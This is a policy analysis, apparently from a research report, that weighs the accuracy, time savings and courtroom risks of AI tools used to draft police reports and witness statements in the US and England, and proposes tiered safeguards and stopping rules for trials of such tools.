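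The AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six aspects of quality that the supervisors rated, with the clearest gap in accuracy. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about four times in 100. This is weaker evidence than it would be if accuracy were the only aspect tested, because the chance of at least one such result among six independent tests is about one in five.

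The researchers also calculated that six lower scores out of six would be unusual if AI made no difference. That calculation assumes the six scores are independent, but they probably aren't, since a supervisor who dislikes a report tends to mark it down on everything. The accuracy result is a reason for concern, but it needs to be repeated with more than 20 AI-assisted reports. It also reflects how accurate the reports seemed to supervisors, not how closely they matched the recordings.

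Software analysis of the text gave a clearer result, and it agrees with Hertfordshire's. The AI-assisted reports were more complex and harder to read.

Developers have published more favourable findings. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), a paper by the makers of one drafting system, describes a test in which 24 experts rated 113 pairs of reports without knowing which had involved AI. The AI-assisted reports scored 4.20 for terminology, against 3.97 for the others, and 4.05 against 3.75 on a second measure. The differences on the other four measures were small and not statistically significant.

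Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* also describes a double-blind study, which the Manchester researchers say found better terminology and coherence but similar completeness, neutrality and objectivity. The two sets of results are so alike that they may come from the same test, in which case they should be counted only once.

The developers' findings do not necessarily contradict Adams's, because a report can use the right terms and read coherently but still contain a false statement. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare AI-assisted and ordinary reports with the recordings and count the serious errors in each. Mustafa and Husain complain that researchers have judged AI tools for police video on acceptance and time saved, but not on whether the output matches the evidence.

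Manchester's supervisors told Boehme and colleagues they had noticed better and more complete reports. Unlike the supervisors in the blind study, they knew their officers were testing an AI tool.

Better reports could also save time later if supervisors sent fewer of them back. The Manchester researchers raised this possibility in 2024, but the blind study doesn't support it, since AI help made no difference to the approval rate. That rate was so low that even a modest improvement could have saved a lot of rewriting.

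### Where the large figures come from

Axon's figure of 82 per cent came from an April 2024 press release quoting an officer whose department was testing Draft One. The officer said that officers there spent 82 per cent less time writing reports. This was a customer's testimonial about writing time, whereas the Manchester trial timed the whole report.

Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, estimate that Draft One has cut report-writing time by nearly 70 per cent, according to TechBriefly. About 70 officers tried it before the department gave it to everyone. The article does not say how the department measured the saving, or whether the figure includes time spent checking the drafts. The estimate could be right for Fort Collins, since departments differ in what they used before. Unlike Manchester, Fort Collins did not publish a comparison with officers who worked without the tool.

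British forecasts are larger and even less grounded in measurement. In its announcement *AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026), the National Police Chiefs' Council expects AI to do more than six million hours of police work a year in England and Wales, a figure that covers many uses besides summaries. The UK government promises in *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* that AI will free officers from paperwork by reviewing and summarising evidence.

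The government's promise is more plausible for searching huge files than for drafting statements. The government says an average fraud case contains millions of documents. As with the video search described earlier, no officer could get through that much material.

The measured benefit of AI office assistants depends heavily on what evaluators count. Arzilli, Lynch and Page, in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, estimated that staff at the UK's pensions and benefits department saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. The UK's Department for Business and Trade ran a trial that relied mainly on diaries, which about a third of participants completed. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that the trial found small time savings on most tasks and losses on some, but no evidence that the department became more productive. Staff in these trials didn't have to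 defend each sentence in court, as police officers may, so checking would probably take up more of any time the police saved.

Most American departments would struggle to measure the time saved themselves. The Federation of American Scientists notes that about three quarters of US law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers. Manchester's researchers calculated that they would need about 700 reports to detect a ten-minute difference, but the actual times varied far more than expected, so they would have needed even more. Small departments could pool their data, or ask the vendor to pay for an independent trial before they sign a contract.

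### Would newer models do better?

The police studies tested early products. Draft One ran on GPT-4 in Manchester, and models have improved greatly since then. According to Techdirt, Axon used the same defence when results from police in Lafayette, Indiana, were disappointing, saying the police had been given early access to an unfinished tool.

A better model should make fewer mistakes, which would reduce the time officers spend on corrections. It might also connect the sections of a complicated account properly, which ADA has struggled to do. But it cannot detect a bruise from audio, and officers would still need to compare the statement with the interview. Software that filled in the separate entries for people and property could save more time than a better model would, provided that officers could check the entries quickly.

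As of May 2026, Adams knew of no independent evaluation that supported the vendors' claims. The most relevant recent result he cites is from medicine. A 2026 study by Rotenstein and colleagues found that AI note-taking saved doctors about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments but did not reduce their work after hours. The doctors had volunteered to use the software, so less keen doctors might save less time.

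British results may follow. The Essex *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2026) record that Essex Police was testing Draft One in June on material written by officers, with live tests to follow. The tests did not cover victim or witness statements, and the committee wanted further targeted testing before the software was used for them. The College of Policing's *Evaluation of AI assistants for policing* sets out a full cost-benefit analysis of CoPA, an assistant that two British forces are piloting. The College expected to finish by March 2026, but its project listing gives no results. CoPA mainly answers officers' questions about law and procedure, so even a good result would be weak evidence about drafting statements.

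### Easier work for some, more work for others

Counting only the minutes saved misses some benefits. Hertfordshire's officers said that ADA let them watch and listen to the victim instead of typing. One officer, who normally took three or four pages of notes, took less than one. Another had time to look up the case history during the call and ask about earlier incidents. An officer with dyslexia reported "huge" time savings and found it easier to build rapport.

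These benefits matter in interviews about domestic abuse, where a victim may say more to someone who is paying attention. However, the evaluators did not interview any victims, and one officer pointed out that nobody had complained about the old method. ADA produced its draft only after the interview, and another officer argued that writing the statement during the interview exposes gaps while there is still time to ask about them.

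If each case takes less effort, managers may expect officers to take on more cases. One of the Hertfordshire officers thought ADA could help with a higher caseload, but only up to a point, because dealing with domestic abuse all day is emotionally exhausting.

When officers spend less time on reports, other people may have to do more of the work. Long before AI, according to ASIS International, officers in Fort Collins dictated their reports onto small cassettes and a transcriptionist typed them. This saved the officers time, but the department had to pay for the typing. With AI, the work moves to the people who check and account for the text.

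Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expected each ADA case that went to court to involve at least three additional documents. The officer in the case would have to tell the prosecution about them, redact them and supply them on request, in addition to the disclosure work described earlier. The evaluators also heard that other staff had begun checking ADA's statements again before the file moved on, which was not part of the official process. Building the tool had taken the equivalent of two full-time officers, and the force also had to pay for licences, transcription and data storage.

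One Hertfordshire officer warned that the Crown Prosecution Service could not handle many more statements if several forces started producing them faster. The same risk exists in the United States, where Christian Quinn, the former deputy police chief on the RTI International podcast, says police often adopt a technology and leave prosecutors to deal with it in court. He wants prosecutors involved from the start. Essex Police consulted prosecutors locally and nationally before it planned its live tests.

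## How can the conditions be weighed against efficiency?

When checking uses up much of the time a tool saves, a police force has to decide how much checking to keep. The UK government wants forces to adopt AI quickly and manage its errors. The Federation of American Scientists wants departments to test each use before they extend it, and the ACLU wants officers to write their reports without AI drafts. All three accept that the software makes mistakes, but they disagree about who should bear the risk while evidence is still being gathered, and about whether better software could ever resolve the dispute.

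### The case for expansion

In January 2026 the UK government published a white paper on police reform that promised £115 million over three years for AI and automation in England and Wales. Of this, £75 million is for PoliceAI and the rest is for other projects, some unrelated to summaries, such as facial recognition vans. The government expects PoliceAI's early work on case files, disclosure, CCTV, crime recording and transcription to free six million hours of police time a year, which it equates to 3,000 full-time staff.

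According to a footnote, officials estimated how many hours existing AI projects had saved for each pound spent, then applied that rate to the new funding. Most of those projects involved redacting files or sorting them by priority. The government calls the result a "rough approximation of magnitude".

The calculation assumes that a pound spent on a case-file assistant saves as much time as a pound spent on redaction software. That is doubtful, because an officer can see whether software has blurred a face but can't tell from a summary alone whether it has left out an alibi. Checking the output therefore probably takes up less of the time saved by redaction software.

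The target has also become less clear. In her June 2026 speech *Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI*, Sarah Jones promised at least six million hours "by the end of 2028" and again compared this to 3,000 officers. The comparison works only if she meant six million hours a year. Six million hours spread over the two and a half years to the end of 2028 would equal about 1,200 officers.

The money could still be well spent even if the estimate is far too high. If forces made the full saving in all three years, the £115 million would work out at about £6.40 per hour freed. If they made a fifth of it, each hour would cost about £32. That might still be good value, though forces also have to pay for licences, training and checking.

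Delay also does harm, because victims can lose faith in a slow investigation and innocent suspects have to wait to clear their names. The UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* describes a kidnapping case in which AI helped police get through 800 hours of footage in three hours, leading to an early guilty plea. Jones also argued that most products rely on the same few models, so one national centre should test them rather than each of the 43 forces doing so. She said AI "will never have a zero-error rate".

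Liberty, a British civil-liberties organisation, replies that voluntary transparency and oversight are already failing and that police forces can't keep "marking their own homework". Victims also may not benefit from the hours saved, because chief constables decide how to use them. An early guilty plea doesn't prove that the evidence was right. The man in the parking dispute might have pleaded guilty because a summary said he "lunged".

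### The case for use under safeguards

The Federation of American Scientists starts with the problem facing a small American police department, which has to choose a product without the staff to test it. The Federation cites a survey in which 62 per cent of officers spent more than two hours a day on reports, and argues that saving even tens of minutes per officer each week would save many departments money.

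It proposes that the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research arm, pay for the tests that no single department would fund. The institute would assess every new product and major update and send the results to all 18,000 or so American law enforcement agencies. Each agency would then write its own plan, begin with lower-risk reports and a small group of officers, and assess each phase before starting the next. Every AI-assisted report would state what the AI did and what information it used.

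Training matters in this plan because of an exercise at Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers gave experienced officers prewritten reports containing made-up details, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of these errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. They had no training in editing AI-generated text, so training might help, but the Federation wants research to show that it does before departments rely on it.

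The plan is weak because nobody would have to follow it. The Federation isn't asking for federal mandates, and hundreds of departments already use the tools without the proposed tests. The Federation also suggests that officers who are comfortable with the technology should use it first, which carries a risk because people with favourable views of AI missed more errors in Beck's experiment. JUSTICE wants a body with the power to set technical standards in England and Wales, which would deal with the first problem. Neither proposal would satisfy people who object to AI-generated drafts altogether.

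### The case against AI-written police reports

Stanley, setting out the ACLU's position, makes two arguments that would still apply if the software became much more accurate. The first is that an AI draft can contaminate the officer's memory. The second, which he takes from Ferguson, is that having to explain a stop or search in writing reminds officers of the legal limits on their power. Supervisors can also see from the explanation whether the officer understands those limits. If software writes the explanation, the department may lose these benefits even when every sentence is true.

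Stanley also objects that vendors sell to police, not defendants, so they have an incentive to design products that suit the police. He wants vendors' hidden instructions to the model to be public, because a vendor could add a single line telling the model to avoid portraying officers as breaking the law. He doesn't claim that any vendor has done this.

One reply is that officers have always made mistakes and left out facts that embarrass them, so a report written by hand isn't a neutral standard. Another is that a ban may lead officers to hide their use of AI. The Federation describes a US immigration agent who used ChatGPT to produce reports, and a judge said this might explain why they were inaccurate. Stanley's argument about discipline is plausible, but he cites no study that measures the effect.

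The ACLU's position is also narrower than a ban on AI in policing, since Stanley would still allow software to transcribe and tidy an officer's own spoken account. His paper is about American police reports and does not address whether an English detective should use AI to search 800 hours of video. He and the Federation nearly agree on one point, because the Federation wants departments to decide whether officers may see AI text before writing down their own observations.

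### Where prosecutors and police leaders have drawn lines

The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, has taken one of the strictest positions. In a September 2024 memo obtained by GeekWire, it told police that officers must write their narratives entirely by themselves. According to Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025), no other American prosecutor's office had publicly announced before then that it would refuse narratives written with AI.

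Besides citing the report that put an officer at the wrong scene, the memo gave reasons for the refusal that were partly meant to protect the police. At the time, Draft One did not keep first drafts or track its own errors or officers' corrections. An officer who testified to a false detail could get a lasting record as an unreliable witness, with no draft to show that the mistake was honest.

Axon replied that an officer must edit, review and approve every report, but the memo had already pointed out that officers check a lot of material under deadline and will miss small errors. Axon's newer option to save first drafts meets one of the memo's objections if a department turns it on, but it does not address the complaint that errors are unmeasured. The office described its refusal as a decision "for now".

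A police department gains little from a report that prosecutors won't accept. The Seattle Police Department (2025), which works with the King County prosecutor's office, said it had no plans to use AI to write reports and mentioned the office's prohibition.

Other prosecutors have warned police without refusing their reports. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the prosecutor in Wayne County, which includes Detroit, told officers to "be cautious". *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that two months later the county attorney's office for the Phoenix area emailed police agencies about AI in their narratives and how to disclose it. Such warnings leave the decision to each department, so the same prosecutor may receive reports produced under different rules.

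In England and Wales, Alex Murray, the head of PoliceAI, called for a pause after some forces began using commercial tools for court statements and other criminal justice work before anyone had fully assessed them. VinciWorks, a compliance-training company, says in its post *Police told to hit pause on AI-generated court statements* that the tools turned interviews into statements and helped prepare disclosure documents. "We need to slow it down a bit," Murray told the *Financial Times*, in remarks that IBTimes UK repeated. He said he had intervened in some cases to stop the rollout, and that accuracy in this work had to be "beyond reasonable doubt".

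Murray's standard of "beyond reasonable doubt" is hard to apply. It describes how sure a court must be of a defendant's guilt after hearing all the evidence. A tester can't use it to decide whether one serious error in 100 statements is acceptable, or one in 10,000. Murray also said that every force would have a policy telling staff to check everything Copilot produces, but such a policy doesn't show that the checks work.

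The wider programme continued despite the pause. Within days the government launched PoliceAI, with plans for up to ten forces to pilot tools that summarise digital evidence. According to Thorne, several rape convictions were under review by August because of the allegations against the Derbyshire detective.

In September the Court of Appeal called the officer's use of Copilot in the Gibson case "deplorable" and held that nobody in a criminal case should ever rely on a statement produced this way. Gibson's appeal still failed on this point because the sentencing judge had relied only on a few facts that the victim had actually given in her interview. Dolan and Hill read the ruling as condemning what the officer did to the evidence, not the technology. On that reading, the court has not decided whether police may use AI to draft a faithful statement.

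Civil courts in England and Wales may restrict AI further. *Поліцейський з Англії попросив ШІ написати показання так, щоб суддя заплакав* (2026), a Ukrainian article in Закон і Бізнес based on *The Guardian*, reports that the Civil Justice Council, which advises on these courts, recommended in October that witnesses of fact declare that AI neither generated nor influenced their statements. If criminal courts adopted the same rule, officers could no longer use AI to draft witness statements, however well they checked the drafts.

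### Matching safeguards to stakes

Murray's pause applies differently to court statements and searches through CCTV, and participants in the British workshops drew similar distinctions. The principle is to check more carefully when an error could do more harm and when later readers are less likely to catch it.

The seriousness of the offence is a poor guide on its own to weighing the conditions against efficiency. The Federation suggests using AI for traffic incidents before felony arrests, which makes sense if only the possible punishment matters. But Ferguson points out that a report may be almost the only evidence in a minor case, while a murder inquiry has many other sources. A force should therefore also consider what the report's reader will decide and what other evidence they will see.

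Suppose an officer in the parking dispute records a 20-minute interview with the neighbour, and the force uses it for a handover note, a summary for the charging decision and a witness statement. The times and sampling rates in the table are invented, and a force would need to replace them with its own measurements.

| | Handover note | Summary for a charging decision | Statement for court |
|---|---|---|---|
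| Review | The interviewing officer checks names, dates and remaining tasks | The officer checks each element of the offence against the recording, and that the software used every source | The officer compares the whole draft with the recording, then the neighbour corrects it |
| Notice to readers | A label on the note | The tool, its sources and time stamps | The same, for the court and the defence as well |
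| Records | Recording and automatic log | Also the first draft and edits | Also each version the neighbour saw |
| Outside checking | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 |
| Minutes to write without AI | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Minutes to generate | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Minutes the safeguards add | 3 | 22 | 42 |
| Net minutes saved | 6 | 6 | −4 |

The handover note gets a light check because the next officer has the recording and can correct a mistake. Three minutes is enough to catch a wrong name or a missing task, though probably not a changed verb.

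The officer spends 17 minutes checking and correcting the charging summary and three minutes on records. The officer concentrates on the elements of the offence, and so would play the few seconds in which the neighbour describes how the man moved and hear "stepped". Outside checkers spend 40 minutes on each summary they sample, which adds two minutes per summary when averaged over all summaries.

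Checking, correcting and recording the statement takes 38 minutes, as in the earlier example, and sampling adds four. Dolan and Hill write that a witness statement must reflect the witness's "own uninfluenced evidence", so the officer has to check all of it, including the parts that seem unimportant. The total excludes the time the neighbour spends reading the statement, because she would also have to read one that the officer wrote by hand.

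On these figures, the force should use AI for the handover and perhaps the charging summary, but officers should write the statement themselves. Another force might decide differently for an officer with dyslexia, who would need far longer than 40 minutes to write it.

The officer has to tell the neighbour about the AI before the interview begins. This safeguard doesn't vary, because nobody knows at that point which documents the recording will feed into.

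### When low stakes become high stakes

The scale works only if each document is used only for its original purpose. An officer who is short of time may copy the handover note into the charging summary. If a force produces 10,000 handover notes a year and officers reuse one in ten this way, 1,000 charging decisions will depend partly on a three-minute check. Even if nobody copies the note, the stakes can rise later. If the man attacks his neighbour, detectives will go back to the note to find out how the dispute began.

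Stanley gives evidence that something similar has happened in the United States. Draft One's default settings exclude felonies and arrests, but by November 2024 Axon executives had said that agencies were "rapidly turning off the restrictions" and that most agencies using the tool used it for all incidents. Those agencies may have had good reasons, but a limit that customers can switch off does little to prevent drift.

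A better barrier would be to make officers generate a new charging summary from the original recordings, with the stricter check, and to stop the software from accepting a handover note as a source. An officer could still retype the note. The label would at least warn the next reader, if it stayed attached when someone copied the text.

### When officers are busy

Review is also the easiest part of the process to cut. In the illustration, reducing the check on a charging summary from 17 minutes to five would triple the time saved, from six minutes to 18. The force would notice the extra time immediately but might never learn of the extra errors. A national target for hours freed makes cutting review more tempting, since there is no matching target for errors caught.

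Axon's experience suggests that police departments dislike even brief checks. The company offers a setting that plants absurd sentences in drafts as a test, but its chief executive said "most agencies are saying no" to it, according to Stanley. The test takes only seconds, so departments may resist longer checks even more.

A force could protect time for review by including it in officers' workloads and forbidding AI drafts when nobody has time to check them. In those cases, the officer would write a shorter document without AI. This rule would be unpopular on a busy night, but without it officers would check drafts least carefully when they are most tired.

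### Conditions that savings cannot buy off

Some of the conditions can't be weighed against efficiency, because no amount of time saved would justify breaking them. If a first draft contains a fact that helps the accused, the prosecution can't withhold it because disclosure takes too long. A court can't accept an invented statement as the neighbour's evidence because the software saved a thousand hours elsewhere. The benefits and harms also fall on different people, and the man charged over the word "lunged" gains little from faster paperwork in other cases.

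These conditions work better as limits than as things to trade for efficiency. A force would first rule out any use that prevents a fair trial, disclosure to the defence or a truthful witness statement, then compare the savings from the uses that remain. It could still adjust how many summaries outsiders sample, how detailed a notice is and which drafts need a second reader.

The line between the two groups isn't always clear. English disclosure rules allow a shortcut when a guilty plea is expected, which shows that the law lets efficiency affect how people exercise their rights. Delay can also damage a fair trial, because witnesses forget. But Parliament and the courts should set those limits in public, and a software setting should not change them unnoticed. Nesta's poll is consistent with this view, since respondents ranked public support above saving money.

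Thorne accepts that checking every significant claim uses up some of the time saved, but argues that in criminal justice this may be "a necessary cost". If a tool saves no time once the necessary checks are done, it makes sense for police not to use it for that task.

### Trials that can end in a no

Some departments have reached that conclusion. According to Techdirt, police in Manchester, New Hampshire, stopped using Draft One in 2024, the same year Anchorage did.

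The British pilots leave less room for such a result. The government says it will run them during 2026–27 and then extend the tools to every force in 2027. Jones was slightly more careful, saying that PoliceAI would assess the tools' performance and "then look to scale". Neither the announcement nor the speech names a result that would cancel the rollout. A force that expects to receive the tool anyway has less reason to report that it doesn't work.

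A staged trial could begin with closed cases, where a mistake can't affect anyone's charge. Next, officers would write real documents by hand while the software produced its own versions for comparison. The software could then draft live handover notes, followed by charging summaries with outside checking. Court statements would come last, if at all. At every stage, the force should also count the errors in documents that officers write without AI, because otherwise it can't tell whether the tool has increased or reduced errors.

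The force should write down its stopping rules before it sees any results. For example, it might tolerate serious errors in no more than 1 per cent of approved charging summaries, have independent checkers examine 300, and agree to stop the trial if seven or more contain a serious error. Under this rule, there is only about a 3 per cent chance of stopping the trial needlessly if the true error rate is 1 per cent, and about an 80 per cent chance of stopping it if the true rate is 3 per cent. Checking more summaries would improve those odds but take longer.

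The trial needs grounds for stopping besides a numerical limit on errors. If an invented fact reaches a court, the force should suspend that use of the summaries immediately, even if it is the first error anyone has found. The trial should also stop if the force isn't keeping first drafts, because the checkers can't then measure what review achieves. And it should stop if there is no worthwhile saving or improvement in quality, since no benefit would then justify the risk.

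The person who applies these rules shouldn't be responsible for meeting the savings target. Drug trials often have an independent committee that can recommend stopping early, and a police trial could do the same. PoliceAI's director showed in June that he was willing to slow forces down, but chief officers make the final decision on which tools to use, so the agreement for each pilot should specify who can end it.

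### Counting justice outcomes beside minutes

A trial that measures only time can miss the most important consequences. If AI saves six minutes on each of 10,000 charging summaries, the force gains 1,000 hours. If police, prosecutors and courts need 50 hours to deal with each case damaged by a faulty summary, 20 extra cases, or one in every 500, would cancel that gain, without counting the harm to the defendant or the victim.

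The force should therefore record how often someone changes a charging decision after checking the original recording, and how often a case collapses or a court criticises a statement because of how police prepared it. It should also record benefits, such as faster charging decisions and fewer victims withdrawing from cases. Breaking the results down by ethnicity, language and disability would show whether the error rate is much higher for some groups even when the average is acceptable.

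Some of the most important outcomes are hard to see. If an omission in a summary leads police to drop a strong case, there is no trial to reveal it. A guilty plea can also hide an error. Independent checkers should therefore compare a random sample of dropped cases and early guilty pleas with the original recordings. The government counts the early guilty plea in its kidnapping example as a success. It may well have been, but a force can only tell by checking whether the evidence supported the plea.
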